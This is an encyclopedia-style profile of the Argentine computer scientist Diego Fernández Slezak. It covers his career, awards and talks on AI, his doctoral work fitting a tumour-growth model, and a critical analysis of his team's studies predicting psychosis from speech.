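# Diego Fernández Slezak: career and research of an Argentine computer scientist

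## Education, academic posts and awards

Diego Fernández Slezak is an Argentine computer scientist at the Universidad de Buenos Aires (UBA), a public university. His best-known research uses computers to find signs of mental illness in the way people speak, and he did much of it with the IBM researcher Guillermo Cecchi and the neuroscientist Mariano Sigman. The work relies on natural language processing, which uses computers to analyse or produce human language, and machine learning, in which a program works out a rule from examples. He also co-founded Entelai, a medical AI company. Tech Health Science's *From language to diagnosis*, a report of an April 2025 symposium, describes him as creator and director of UBA's Applied Artificial Intelligence Laboratory.

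### Degrees and research career

Fernández Slezak earned both of his degrees at UBA. According to the public register of CONICET, Argentina's national research council, he studied for his licenciatura in computer science from 1998 to 2003 and for his doctorate from 2004 to 2010. The licenciatura is the main first degree at Argentine universities. In the sciences it usually takes five years or more and ends with a thesis, so it is closer to a combined bachelor's and master's than to a bachelor's alone, and graduates can go straight on to a doctorate. In his doctoral research he fitted a mathematical model of tumour growth to data, a different subject from his later work on language.

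In his later career, Fernández Slezak has had two employers on the same campus, UBA and CONICET. He teaches in the Departamento de Computación, part of UBA's Faculty of Exact and Natural Sciences (Exactas). CONICET, a separate national body, pays career researchers a salary and places them in institutes, many of which it runs jointly with universities. His is the Instituto de Investigación en Ciencias de la Computación (ICC). An earlier copy of the register, from November 2025, lists CONICET, UBA and Exactas as the three bodies above the ICC.

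CONICET approved the ICC in 2015, when Fernández Slezak's career was already under way. Sebastián Uchitel, a professor in UBA's Departamento de Computación, won the open competition for director and took office in June 2016. He explained the institute's purpose in an interview in the department's bulletin, *Conectados* (2016). Many CONICET researchers already worked in the department, but CONICET was channelling grants, staff and faster paperwork through institute programmes that a university department could not apply to. The new institute would also have its own budget for shared experimental equipment. The request for money and support staff was still pending when Uchitel gave the interview.

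The register copy of 26 May 2026 lists Fernández Slezak as an independent researcher at the ICC. This is the middle of the five ranks in CONICET's research career: assistant (*asistente*), adjunct (*adjunto*), independent (*independiente*), principal (*principal*) and superior (*superior*). An assistant researcher works under a director. An independent researcher has either produced original work of some importance and can choose topics and plan research without supervision, or has stood out as a member of a strong team. The two higher ranks are for people with a larger body of recognised work, and comparatively few researchers reach the top one.

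The register gives his current rank but not the years he entered or was promoted. He was already a CONICET researcher when El Cronista profiled him in *Una app argentina promete detectar enfermedades mentales con un smartphone*, an undated article published after a Google award of August 2016. He had reached the independent rank by June 2024, when ASIPI, the Inter-American Association of Intellectual Property, listed him as a keynote speaker with a short biography. The dates of his first promotions and the exact year of the latest one remain unknown.

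### Teaching and supervision

His teaching career is less well documented. Microsoft Research listed him in 2014 as an assistant professor in UBA's computer science department, but this is weak evidence of his exact rank. UBA ranks its professors as *adjunto*, *asociado* and *titular*, and "assistant professor" is a common English translation of *adjunto*. However, Microsoft gave the same title to all seven academics it honoured that year, whatever their universities called them. The department's own bulletin in 2016 and ASIPI's biography in 2024 both called him a professor without specifying a rank. These sources indicate that he was a professor at Exactas by 2014 and still one in 2024, but they don't list the courses he taught.

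In May 2026 CONICET's entry for Fernández Slezak listed ten people whom he directs or co-directs, or has in the past. Eight were listed as scholars, who hold CONICET grants for doctoral or postdoctoral work. The other two, Facundo Carrillo and Bruno Bianchi, had joined CONICET's research career. Carrillo was the student on the project that won the Google award in 2016. Bianchi, whom Fernández Slezak co-directed, was still listed as a scholar in November 2025. In the entry's summary, which researchers write themselves, Fernández Slezak describes his field as artificial intelligence applied to neuroscience and cognitive science, particularly the use of natural language processing to characterise mental states.

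### Awards

Accounts of his career repeatedly mention five awards, whose subjects follow his change of field. The first two date from his doctorate. According to his ASIPI speaker biography, he won the prize of Fundación YPF, the foundation of Argentina's national oil company, and an IBM PhD Fellowship for his work on parameter estimation in complex biological models, which means finding the settings that make a model's output match observed data. The biography gives no year for either. Microsoft Research also lists the IBM fellowship. The YPF prize is the least well documented of the five because the source for it is the speaker biography, which speakers commonly supply themselves, but there is no particular reason to doubt it.

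In 2014 Fernández Slezak became one of seven Microsoft Research Faculty Fellows, chosen from five world regions in the programme's tenth year. According to Microsoft Research's *Nurturing the future of computer science* (2014), the fellowship gives early-career academics cash, software, conference invitations and contact with Microsoft's researchers, so that they can spend less time writing grant proposals. He was the only fellow that year from a Latin American university, and four of the others worked at MIT, Cornell, Columbia and Stanford. The announcement describes his research as text analysis in very large repositories "to find stereotyped patterns in human thought", intended for use in mental health and education.

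Two years later, the Google Research Award for Latin America funded *Diagnóstico en una caja* ("Diagnosis in a box"), with Fernández Slezak as professor and Carrillo as student (Google, 2016). The project aimed to build a tool for psychiatrists that would capture markers of psychiatric and neurological illness. Fernández Slezak told the university's press that a psychiatrist would record an interview on a tablet, phone or computer, Google's software would transcribe it, and the program would compute indices from the transcript to help with the diagnosis. The winners received a monthly payment for one year.

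Google chose 24 projects from more than 400 proposals in 13 countries, according to the Departamento de Computación, UBA, and Fernández Slezak's project was the first from Argentina to win the award. Seven of the 24 were extensions of projects Google had already funded in 2015, so the odds for a newcomer were somewhat longer than those totals suggest. Seventeen of the 24 went to Brazilian universities. Exactas UBA's *Cable 890* (2016), the faculty's newsletter, reported the award on 9 August. Speaking from the ceremony in Belo Horizonte, Fernández Slezak said he valued the award first for the visibility it gave the project in the region and abroad, and then for the money.

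In 2023 Fernández Slezak received a Konex Diploma of Merit in information sciences and artificial intelligence. The Konex awards honour a decade of a person's career rather than a proposal. Fundación Konex, a private Argentine foundation, covers a different field each year and returns to science and technology every ten years. It presented 100 diplomas in that field on 12 September 2023 at UBA's law faculty, according to its *Konex Awards*. CIDCA, a food-technology research centre with two winners of its own, reported that the jury chose five people in each of twenty disciplines. The news site Medios Rioja lists Fernández Slezak among the winners whom the economy minister, Sergio Massa, received, and gives the period under review as 2013 to 2022. It also lists Uchitel, the ICC's director in 2016, in the same discipline. The foundation presented a higher award, the Platinum Konex, that October,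 but ASIPI's June 2024 biography of Fernández Slezak lists only the diploma.

### Talks and stated views on AI

He has spoken to general audiences since at least 2016, when he and Santiago Ceria presented *Conversatorio de la Ciencia*, a programme on the channel Tecnópolis TV in which they interviewed AI researchers. In his conversation with El Cronista that year, he compared the psychiatric tool to the X-ray that a specialist orders after examining an injured ankle. The tool would show the doctor something that the eye misses, and the doctor would weigh it against everything else about the patient before making a diagnosis. He called this augmented reality, as opposed to automatic diagnosis, and a "Pokemon Go of the mind".

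He told the newspaper that computers could detect practically any neurological or psychiatric illness with evident symptoms in movement or speech. This was a forecast, since he said in the same interview that his group could detect three or four such illnesses well, all of them in laboratory experiments.

In June 2024 he spoke to the intellectual property lawyers of ASIPI. The programme included an hour-long workshop on AI tools on 4 June. Fernandez Slezak's slides, *Inteligencia Artificial 2024* (2024), begin with the chess champion Garry Kasparov, who recalled sensing a new kind of intelligence across the board in 1996. They then turn to ChatGPT and how generative AI works, which he explains by counting.

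An image 512 pixels wide and 512 high has 262,144 pixels. With 24-bit colour, each pixel can take any of 2²⁴ values, or about 16.8 million. Each pixel's value is independent of the others, so the number of possible images is 2²⁴ raised to the power 262,144. These include every photograph that anyone could ever take at that size, along with every painting and every page of text, but nearly all the rest are coloured static.

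The slides then show a website that displays realistic faces of people who do not exist, and the phrase "exploring universes". The speaker has to supply the argument connecting these steps, but the idea is easy enough to follow. An image generator has learned from examples roughly where the recognisable pictures lie in this enormous collection, and the user's written prompt steers it to one region or another. This is a good way to explain the subject to people without mathematics because it doesn't require an account of neural networks.

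The slide after the correct formula wrongly gives the total as "4.34 billones", which in Spanish means 4.34 million million. The formula gives a number about 1.9 million digits long, while the usual estimate for the atoms in the observable universe has around 80 digits. The mistake may have come from multiplying the number of colours by the number of pixels, which gives about 4.4 million million, instead of raising the first to the power of the second. The difference matters for the lesson because a computer that checked a million images a second would get through 4.34 million million in about fifty days, and nobody would need a clever method for finding the good ones. No computer could list the true collection, so a generator has to learn where to look.

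He also gave the lawyers the example of a search engine for the legal opinions of the Province of Buenos Aires. It covers a million documents and serves 20 lawyers and 200 assistants. It uses embeddings, which turn each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings have similar lists. A search can therefore find a relevant opinion even when its wording differs from the query. One of the next steps on the slide was to use large language models to draft and fill in templates.

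His closing advice was to reject "technological obscurantism". He said people should understand what these systems do, though not necessarily how they do it, and should stay critical by looking for their limits and testing them systematically. On medicine, the slides use the term "augmented intelligence", as in 2016. They list three uses for AI in medical imaging. Two of them, giving a scan a second reading and measuring things that doctors could not measure before, leave the doctor's role unchanged. The third, triage, goes a little further than the X-ray comparison because, unlike an X-ray machine, the software helps to decide which scans to analyse, partly to reduce costs.

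He discussed the relation between human and artificial intelligence again on 25 April 2025, at a symposium that Entelai organised with Fleni, an Argentine neurological institution. Tech Health Science reports that he and Lucía Crivelli, Fleni's head of neuropsychology, drew parallels between the two and discussed how each might learn from the other. The article quotes Crivelli at length, including on her joint project with Fernández Slezak to detect early cognitive decline from speech and facial gestures, but does not quote him.

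## Doctoral research: fitting a model of tumour growth

Before he turned to language, Fernández Slezak worked on parameter estimation. In *When the Optimal Is Not the Best* (2010), he and his colleagues fitted a model of a small tumour to a growth curve and found that the closest fit required biologically unrealistic parameter values. His co-authors were Cecilia Suárez and Guillermo Marshall of UBA, and Guillermo Cecchi and Gustavo Stolovitzky of IBM's Watson research centre in New York.

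The paper came out in October 2010, the year his doctorate ended, and credits a Fundación YPF scholarship and a summer internship at IBM with supporting him. Nothing in the paper identifies it as part of his thesis. The thesis's title, supervisors and exact date are unconfirmed, and it is missing from the publication list of his research group, the Laboratorio de Sistemas Complejos, on the University of Buenos Aires website.

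The list does show how he came to the subject. Marshall had published since the 1990s on how metal deposits grow under an electric current, and by 2004 the group was also studying the use of currents to destroy tumours. *Terapias alternativas contra el cáncer basadas en la aplicación de campos eléctricos* (Marshall and Suárez, 2010) presents this type of treatment to general readers. Fernández Slezak's first listed work on tumours is a 2004 conference presentation on early attempts at this treatment. He also worked on linking computers into grids, on measuring heart rate and on the solar panels of an Argentine satellite mission.

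### The tumour model

A very young tumour has no blood vessels and lives on nutrients that seep in from outside. Researchers can grow similar tumours in the laboratory as spheroids, small balls of cancer cells. The mathematicians John Ward and John King published a model of such a tumour in 1997. It treats the tumour as a perfect sphere, so conditions depend only on time and distance from the centre. The model tracks three quantities: the density of living cells *n*, the nutrient concentration *c*, and the speed at which cells move outwards or inwards.

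Dividing cells use up nutrient, so there is less of it towards the centre. The local nutrient level sets how fast cells divide and die:

division rate = *c* / (*c* + *c*<sub>c</sub>)

death rate = 1 − σ*c* / (*c* + *c*<sub>d</sub>)

Each division adds the volume of one cell. A dead cell keeps a fraction δ of its volume, so each death removes 1 − δ of a cell's volume. The tissue therefore expands locally at a rate of [division rate − (1 − δ) × death rate] × *n*. This pushes neighbouring cells outwards, or draws them inwards if the rate is negative. The tumour's surface moves with the cells there.

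The 2010 study left six parameters free and fixed four others at Ward and King's values. In *Nonlinear PDE System as Model of Avascular Tumor Growth* (2007), Fernández Slezak, Soba and colleagues had already solved the equations for a range of settings. The table gives the values they used for normal growth, with nutrient levels measured relative to the level at the surface.

| Parameter | Meaning | Normal value (2007) |
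|---|---|---|
| δ | Volume of a dead cell as a fraction of a living one | 0.5 |
| σ | Part of the death rate that ample nutrient prevents | 0.9 |
| β | Nutrient that cell division consumes | 0.005 |
| *c*<sub>c</sub> | Nutrient level at which division reaches half its maximum rate | 0.1 |
| *c*<sub>d</sub> | Nutrient level that gives half the possible protection from death | 0.05 |
| *c*<sub>bd</sub> | Nutrient level at the surface | 1 (by definition) |

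With these values, the tumour grows at its rim while its core dies. Cells at the surface divide at a rate of 0.91 and die at a rate of 0.14. Where the nutrient falls to a hundredth of its surface level, the division rate is 0.09 and the death rate is 0.85.

With the normal settings, the radius grew by about 2 micrometres an hour. Halving β, *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>d</sub> raised the rate to 3, and doubling them lowered it to 1. In a companion paper, *Numerical simulation of avascular tumor growth* (Fernández Slezak, Suárez and colleagues, 2007), the same team reported checking the model against real spheroids.

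The 2007 work also reported chaos in a simplified version of the model that follows only *n* and *c*. This is doubtful because, by the Poincaré–Bendixson theorem, a system of two continuously changing quantities with fixed rules cannot be chaotic. The irregular curves probably came from the numerical method. The 2010 paper does not rely on this claim.

### The data and the cost function

For the 2010 study the team used synthetic data. They started from a Gompertz curve, which rises slowly, then quickly, and then levels off:

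volume = 7.6 exp(−12 exp(−0.121*t*))

In earlier experiments, curves of this type had matched the growth of real spheroids to within measurement error. The team added 5% random noise, similar to that in real experiments, and converted the volumes to radii.

They then needed a cost function, a single number for how badly the model misses the data. They used the sum of squared differences:

χ²(θ) = Σ<sub>k</sub> (*y*<sub>k</sub>(θ) − data<sub>k</sub>)²

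Here θ stands for the six parameters, *y*<sub>k</sub>(θ) is the radius that the model predicts at time point *k*, and data<sub>k</sub> is the radius on the synthetic curve. The sum runs over 100 time points, and the unit of length is the tumour's starting radius.

### Searching for the best fit

With two parameters, a cost function would look like a landscape in which height represents cost. The lowest point is the global minimum. The bottom of any other valley is a local minimum, where every small step leads uphill, so a method that only moves downhill can get stuck there.

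The team therefore tried four search methods, each from 64 starting points, which were all the combinations of two values for each of the six parameters. Levenberg-Marquardt calculates how each parameter affects each error and chooses a step accordingly. MIGRAD estimates the curvature of the landscape from the slopes along its path. Downhill simplex doesn't use slopes; it compares the cost at seven points and moves the worst one. Parallel tempering takes random steps, some of them uphill, and runs many copies at different "temperatures", with the hotter copies moving more freely.

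Levenberg-Marquardt did best, with a lowest cost of about 2. MIGRAD and parallel tempering reached about 20, and simplex reached only the hundreds. Over 100 time points, a cost of 2 corresponds to a typical error of 0.14 starting radii, and a cost of 20 to 0.45. The comparison is a little unfair to MIGRAD because the team stopped some of its runs at a preset limit before they finished.

One simulated tumour could take several minutes on a single node of Blue Gene, IBM's supercomputer, and the whole search took months on thousands of nodes. The team drew the landscape from more than 100,000 evaluations, but a regular grid of 100,000 points in six dimensions has fewer than seven values per parameter. So Fernández Slezak and colleagues were right to write only that they had found what "seems to be" the global minimum.

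The landscape was extremely rugged, and it stayed that way when the team removed the noise and fitted the smooth Gompertz curve. The algebra makes this unsurprising. If *g* is the smooth curve and *e* the noise, each squared error is

(*y* − *g* − *e*)² = (*y* − *g*)² − 2*e*(*y* − *g*) + *e*²

The last term is the same for every choice of parameters, so it raises the whole landscape without changing its shape. The middle term largely cancels over 100 points, because the noise is positive about as often as it is negative. The ruggedness must therefore come from the remaining term, the mismatch between the model and the smooth curve.

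Some of it may also come from how the team plotted the results. They showed cost against *c*<sub>c</sub> and *c*<sub>bd</sub>, averaged over whatever values of the other four parameters the searches had visited, so neighbouring points could represent quite different tumours. Searches from different starting points often reached similar costs with very different parameters, which is better evidence for many local minima.

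### Why the best fit was not the right one

The team judged the fits by β and *c*<sub>c</sub>, which had been measured well in the laboratory. They sorted each method's 64 end points into seven clusters and averaged the parameters in each. Levenberg-Marquardt and parallel tempering each produced only one cluster whose average fell within the measured range, and in both cases another cluster had a lower cost. The apparent global minimum had unrealistic values of both β and *c*<sub>c</sub>. The realistic clusters followed the growth curve reasonably well, but their errors were larger than the noise could explain.

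A small example, adapted from one in the paper, shows how this can happen. Suppose that something grows from zero and its true size at time *t* is *t* + *t*³. A researcher who doesn't know this fits the model *at* + *bt*², in which *a* is the initial growth rate. The correct value of *a* is 1, and a negative value would make no sense. The researcher measures the size at times 1, 2 and 3, without error.

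| Time | True size | Closest fit (*a* = −3.4, *b* = 4.4) | Best fit with *a* = 1 (*b* = 2.8) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1.05 | 3.82 |
| 2 | 10 | 10.95 | 13.27 |
| 3 | 30 | 29.68 | 28.35 |
| Cost | | 1.9 | 16.7 |
| 0.5 (not used in fitting) | 0.625 | −0.58 | 1.20 |

The closest fit has an impossible starting growth rate and predicts a negative size at time 0.5. The fit with the correct *a* has almost nine times the error but predicts the new point better. The model has no *t*³ term, so the fitting procedure distorts *a* and *b* to compensate for the missing term.

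In the paper's version, with continuous data from time 0 to time *T*, the best value of *a* is 1 − (2/5)*T*². This gives 0.9 when *T* is 0.5 and −9 when *T* is 5. More data makes the estimate worse because the later data come from a range where the model is less accurate. The authors therefore suggested refitting the model over a different range as a practical test, and distrusting it if the parameters change dramatically.

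### Choosing among near-optimal fits

The authors proposed keeping every parameter set that fits reasonably well and using other experiments to choose among them. For each data set, they would list all the parameter sets whose cost is no more than a tolerance ε², then look for sets that appear on every list. They would make ε as small as possible while leaving at least one set in common. If even the smallest workable ε is large, the model is too crude and needs refining. For the tumour, they suggested growing spheroids at other nutrient levels and measuring the size of the dead core.

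The method is closer to optimisation than the paper suggests, because finding the smallest ε that leaves a common set is the same as minimising the largest of the separate costs. With this cost function, a very good fit to one experiment cannot make up for a bad fit to another.

The team did not carry out the extra experiments, but their results show why these would matter. The two realistic clusters had similar parameters except for *c*<sub>d</sub>, which was ten million times smaller in the Levenberg-Marquardt cluster. Its values there were around 10⁻⁸, which practically removes starvation from the model, since cells then die at the same low rate almost regardless of how little nutrient they have. That cluster was therefore very unrealistic in *c*<sub>d</sub>, although it was realistic in the two parameters the team checked. The radius curve could not reveal this because it barely depends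 on *c*<sub>d</sub> in that region, but the size of the dead core might reveal it.

### Overfitting, model error and "sloppy" models

Some early readers thought the result was ordinary overfitting, in which a flexible model fits the noise in its data. Commenting on *Optimal according to what* (2010), a post about the paper on the blog Robust Mathematical Modeling, Yaroslav Bulatov wrote that overfitting seemed not to be widely known in computational biology. An anonymous commenter blamed the lack of regularisation, a penalty added to the cost function to discourage extreme or overly complex solutions.

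The authors did discuss overfitting, and compared their proposal to cross-validation, the standard practice of testing a model on data held back from the fitting. But the trouble is that the model is wrong in some respect, which is not quite the same as overfitting. The small example above has no noise to fit, and more data normally reduces overfitting, whereas here it can make the parameters worse. The commenters still had a point, because a penalty for straying from the measured values of β and *c*<sub>c</sub> would have done automatically what the team did by hand. A generic penalty that pulls parameters towards zero would not have helped with *c*<sub>d</sub>, which was already far too small.

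The study's main limitation is that its growth curve came from the Gompertz formula, so there are no true values of the six parameters to check the results against. It would have been useful to generate a curve from the tumour model with known parameters and see whether the searches recovered them. If they failed, the problem would lie in the radius curve or the search methods, since the model would match the data exactly. The study also covers only one model and one growth curve, so it shows that the best fit can be misleading but not how often.

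The insensitivity to *c*<sub>d</sub> connects the paper to research on "sloppy" models, in which a few combinations of parameters control nearly all the behaviour and the rest can vary enormously with little effect, often because a change in one parameter can compensate for a change in another. In the tumour model, however, the least important combination was essentially *c*<sub>d</sub> alone, so the data barely constrained its value.

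Later work on sloppy models complicates the advice to add experiments. In *The Limitations of Model-Based Experimental Design and Parameter Estimation in Sloppy Systems*, White, Tolman and colleagues (2016) studied a model of cell signalling with 48 parameters. After the original fit, the parameters were uncertain by factors of 50 to a million, yet the model correctly predicted the results of new experiments. Other researchers had chosen five experiments that should determine every parameter to within 10%. White and colleagues simulated these experiments using a more detailed, 70-parameter model in place of the real system. When they fitted the 48-parameter model to the results, its predictions became less accurate. They found the same with a model of DNA repair, which had six parameters, like the tumour model, according to lecture slides by their co-author Transtrum (2017).

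White and colleagues' explanation is that experiments chosen to expose every parameter can also expose details that the model leaves out. Under the 2010 proposal, this would produce a large ε, which signals that the model should be refined. They recommend comparing several models of increasing detail, and put less weight on finding any one model's true parameters.

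## Speech and mental illness: work with Guillermo Cecchi and Mariano Sigman

Fernández Slezak moved from studying tumours to studying speech with Cecchi, his co-author on the tumour paper, and Sigman, who was then in the physics department at Exactas. How the three met is unclear, but they were publishing together by October 2010.

Their earliest known joint paper, *Response time distributions in rapid chess* (Sigman, Etchemendy and colleagues, 2010), used online games to study how people make decisions when time is short. Their program downloaded games from a free chess server, and a chess engine scored each position by looking eight moves ahead. In about 91,000 games with three minutes per player, people moved quickly at the start and end and slowly in the middle, and this pattern was more marked among stronger players. The time a player took also depended on how long the previous moves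 had taken, including the opponent's, so the current position alone cannot explain it. When the opponent had 20 to 30 seconds left, being about eight seconds behind on the clock cancelled out the advantage of an extra knight or bishop.

People also produce a lot of speech outside the laboratory. In 2014 the three men published a study of how drugs affect speech, working with Fernández Slezak's student Facundo Carrillo, Gillinder Bedi of Columbia University's psychiatry department, and another colleague. Fernández Slezak told El Cronista that psychiatrists had advised the team on what to look for in the speech of ecstasy users and of people with bipolar disorder or schizophrenia. He said that after the results came out, people with other problems, such as alcoholism and obesity, began to contact the team.

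### The 2015 study of young people at high risk

Psychosis is a loss of contact with reality, typically with hallucinations or delusions. Young people with mild or early symptoms are at "clinical high risk", but most never develop a psychotic illness, and clinicians have trouble telling who will. Speech may offer clues because people with schizophrenia often jump between unrelated ideas or say very little.

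Bedi, Carrillo and colleagues (2015), in *Automated analysis of free speech predicts psychosis onset in high-risk youths*, tested whether a computer could predict psychosis from a single interview. The participants were 34 people aged 14 to 27 who had sought help in New York. In an interview of about an hour, each described changes they had experienced, what had helped, and what they expected of the future. Staff then assessed their symptoms every three months for up to 2.5 years. Five participants developed schizophrenia or the related schizoaffective disorder, between 3 and 16 months after the interview.

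The other 29 did not develop psychosis during follow-up, though the team followed seven of them for less than the full 2.5 years. The team excluded one more person, who had stayed free of psychosis for 1.5 years but may have developed it after the study. With only five cases, excluding even one person can affect the results.

Staff at Columbia and the New York State Psychiatric Institute, rather than Fernández Slezak, recruited and interviewed the participants and decided who had developed psychosis. The psychiatrist Cheryl Corcoran took part in the ratings. Fernández Slezak's post in computer science and his description of his field suggest that he worked on the computing side with Carrillo and Cecchi, but it is unclear how they divided that work. Although this is the best-known study he worked on, he is the fourth of ten authors, so it would be wrong to call it his.

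### How the method works

Like the legal search engine, the method uses vectors, or lists of numbers. Latent Semantic Analysis counts how often words occur together in a large collection of texts, in this case educational materials, and gives each word a vector of 300 to 400 numbers. Words that appear in similar contexts get vectors that point in similar directions.

The team's program split each transcript into phrases and averaged the vectors of the words in each phrase. It measured how close two phrases were in meaning by the cosine of the angle between their vectors. The cosine is 1 when the vectors point the same way, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they point in opposite directions. First-order coherence is the average over all pairs of consecutive phrases:

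first-order coherence = average of cos(*L*<sub>i</sub>, *L*<sub>i+1</sub>)

Here *L*<sub>i</sub> is the vector of phrase number *i*. Second-order coherence does the same for phrases that have one other phrase between them.

An invented example with two numbers per word shows the calculation. The cosine of two vectors (*a*, *b*) and (*c*, *d*) is (*ac* + *bd*) divided by the product of the vectors' lengths. All three phrase vectors below have length 5.

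| Phrase | Word vectors | Phrase vector | Cosine with previous phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dogs bark | (6, 0), (2, 6) | (4, 3) | |
| Cats purr | (5, 1), (1, 7) | (3, 4) | (12 + 12) / 25 = 0.96 |
| Rents rose | (−5, 2), (−3, 4) | (−4, 3) | (−12 + 12) / 25 = 0 |

The average coherence of this text is 0.48 and the minimum is 0. The team used the minimum for its predictions because it marks the most abrupt change of subject in the interview. They combined it with the number of words in the longest phrase and how often the speaker used determiners such as "which" and "that", adjusted for phrase length. Short phrases and few determiners suggest simpler sentences.

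To test the coherence score, Bedi and colleagues shuffled some of the sentences in chapters from six classic books, including *Moby Dick* and *Pride and Prejudice*. The more sentences they moved, the lower the score fell. This is good evidence that the score responds to disorder in a text, but it doesn't show whether the disorder in a patient's speech is of the same kind.

The three measures place each person at a point in three-dimensional space. The team's classifier draws the convex hull of the points for people who did not develop psychosis, the smallest shape without dents that contains them all. It predicts psychosis for anyone outside the hull. The team described testing the classifier on one person at a time, drawing the hull without that person and checking whether the person fell inside it.

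All five people who developed psychosis fell outside the hull, and the paper reports 100% accuracy. Classifiers based on the clinical symptom ratings reached at most 79%.

### How far the 100% figure can be trusted

The clinical ratings were an easy benchmark to beat. Since 29 of the 34 participants did not develop psychosis, predicting "no psychosis" for everyone would have been right 85% of the time but missed every case, so accuracy is a poor measure when one outcome is rare. The clinical ratings correctly identified two of the five cases and produced four false alarms. This may be partly because the team had used the same symptom scale to select participants, which would leave smaller differences between them.

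Sensitivity, the share of true cases that a test finds, is more informative here. The classifier found all five true cases, but with so few people the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 48% to 100%. The lower limit is the fifth root of 0.025, because a test with that sensitivity would find five out of five cases only 2.5% of the time.

The reported specificity, the share of people without the illness whom the test correctly clears, is a more serious problem. It is also 100%, which the procedure described in the paper cannot produce. Leaving out a point at a corner of the hull shrinks the hull, so the point then lies outside it. A solid three-dimensional hull has at least four corners, so the test must misclassify at least four of the 29. Specificity can be at most 25 out of 29, or 86%, and overall accuracy at most 30 out of 34, or 88%.

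A hull around 29 scattered points would usually have more than four corners. With six corners, accuracy would drop to 82%, lower than the accuracy of predicting that nobody would fall ill. The most likely explanation for the reported figure is that the team compared the 29 points with a hull that already included them. The five people who developed psychosis were not used to build the hull, so their result is unaffected.

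The team also checked whether chance could explain the result. They repeatedly picked five of the 29 at random and found that all five fell outside the hull of the other 24 less than 5% of the time. This suggests that the real cases were unusual, but it doesn't rule out a false-alarm rate of around half. If each person had a 50% chance of falling outside, independently of the others, all five would do so only about 3% of the time.

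The team also chose the measures using the same 34 people. They calculated the minimum, mean, median and spread of both kinds of coherence, and the frequency of every grammatical category, then kept the coherence measure that contributed most to the classification. They had a better reason for adding phrase length, since clinicians already knew that speech often becomes sparse as psychosis develops. With dozens of measures and only five cases, some combination could easily separate the groups by luck. Leaving out one person at a time does not correct for this if that person's data already helped determine which measures were chosen. Bedi and colleagues acknowledged that their sample was too small to divide into training and test groups, and that the accuracy might be lower in a larger, separate sample.

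Using the minimum is also a problem because it can only stay the same or fall as an interview gets longer. A talkative person has more chances to change the subject abruptly, and the transcriber has more chances to make a bad mistake. The paper does not describe any adjustment of the coherence score for length.

Coherence was also only weakly linked to the participants' symptoms. Together, the three speech measures had a correlation of 0.57 with the totals for psychotic symptoms and negative symptoms (losses of normal function, such as saying little). Almost all of this association came from the two measures of sentence structure. Phrase length had a weight of −0.68 in the underlying formula and determiners −0.54, but coherence only −0.02. The speech measures did not correlate significantly with the full set of symptom ratings.

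### The 2018 follow-up

Corcoran, Carrillo and colleagues (2018) then tried the method on more people. In *Prediction of psychosis across protocols and risk cohorts using automated language analysis*, they analysed speech from 59 people at high risk of psychosis at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), 19 of whom developed it within two years. Fernández Slezak and Cecchi were again co-authors, but Sigman was not.

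The UCLA participants had retold a story, answered questions about it and made up one of their own. Their answers averaged fewer than 20 words, too short for comparing sentences, so the team compared words that were five to eight places apart. The team used 14 measures in the analysis. They chose eleven because these differed between the UCLA participants who developed psychosis and those who did not, and took the other three from the New York study. The program condensed the measures into four factors and used them to estimate each person's chance of developing psychosis.

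| Group | People | Reported accuracy | Accuracy from always choosing the larger group |
|---|---|---|---|
| UCLA, used for training | 59 | 83% | 68% |
| New York, the second cohort | 34 | 79% | 85% |
| UCLA patients with recent-onset psychosis and healthy controls | 37 | 72% | 57% |

The 83% is a clear improvement on 68%, but it has the same weakness as the 2015 result, because the team selected most of the measures using the same people they tested them on. The 79% should come from a fairer test, because the New York participants were not used to train the final model. However, these were the same 34 people as in the 2015 study, which had supplied three of the 14 measures. The program correctly classified 24 of the 29 who did not develop psychosis and three of the five who did, for a total of 27 out of 34. This was the same total as for the clinical ratings in 2015.

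The result is still some evidence that speech is informative. Given a random New York participant who developed psychosis and another who did not, the model would give the first a higher risk score 72% of the time. The clinical ratings in 2015 did so 47% of the time, slightly worse than chance. But the model found three of only five cases, so the 95% confidence interval for its sensitivity runs from about 15% to 95%. The team also rescaled and rotated the New York data as a group to match the UCLA data before testing. A clinic could not do this for one new patient without first collecting data from a group of its own.

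In the comparison with recent-onset patients, the patients were on average 15.8 years old and the healthy controls 18.0. Corcoran and colleagues found that several coherence measures rose with age among the high-risk participants, so some of the 72% may reflect age rather than illness.

The follow-up did not reproduce the 2015 rule. Sentence length no longer predicted psychosis, perhaps because the answers were short, and possessive pronouns such as "my" and "their" became the main grammatical marker. When the team drew a convex hull for the UCLA group, 11 of the 19 people who developed psychosis fell outside it, compared with all five in 2015. The automated measures did agree well with the earlier hand-coded analysis of the same UCLA transcripts (correlation 0.71). This supports the idea that the computer was detecting real features of language, which is a more modest finding than predicting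 illness from them.

Cecchi and Corcoran continued this work without Fernández Slezak. In *Automated Analysis of Recent-Onset and Prodromal Schizophrenia* (2018), they applied the convex hull method to 18 patients and 12 controls. It missed only one patient, but its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was 80%. They noted that the differences between patients and controls did not follow obviously from those seen before the onset of illness.

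### Where speech-based prediction stands in 2026

These two studies still make up much of the direct evidence on whether language measures predict psychosis. A systematic review from April 2026, *Linguistic Markers in At-Risk Mental States Using Natural Language Processing*, included only three studies that examined this question. Two were the 2015 and 2018 papers, which share the 34 New York participants. The third, by Rezaii and colleagues, reported 90% accuracy based on how little content people's speech carried and how often they used words about voices and sounds.

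A recent attempt in Singapore had less success. Tan, Lieu and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting Ultra-High Risk Outcomes Using Linguistic and Acoustic Measures*, studied 41 high-risk people, 12 of whom developed psychosis within a year of the recording. None of their five models predicted psychosis significantly better than chance. The best model had a balanced accuracy of 60% (confidence interval 28% to 76%), compared with 50% for guessing. Coherence did not differ between the people who developed psychosis, those who remained at risk and those who recovered.

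This was not a close replication of the New York study. The participants spoke for only 45 seconds, as if entering a competition for the most interesting person in Singapore, and the team measured coherence between neighbouring words using a newer method than Latent Semantic Analysis. The negative result is therefore stronger evidence against a quick speech test than against one based on an hour-long interview. Two of the models predicted better than chance who would recover from high-risk status, but the lower ends of their confidence intervals were only 51% and 52%, and the team had tested ten combinations of model and outcome.

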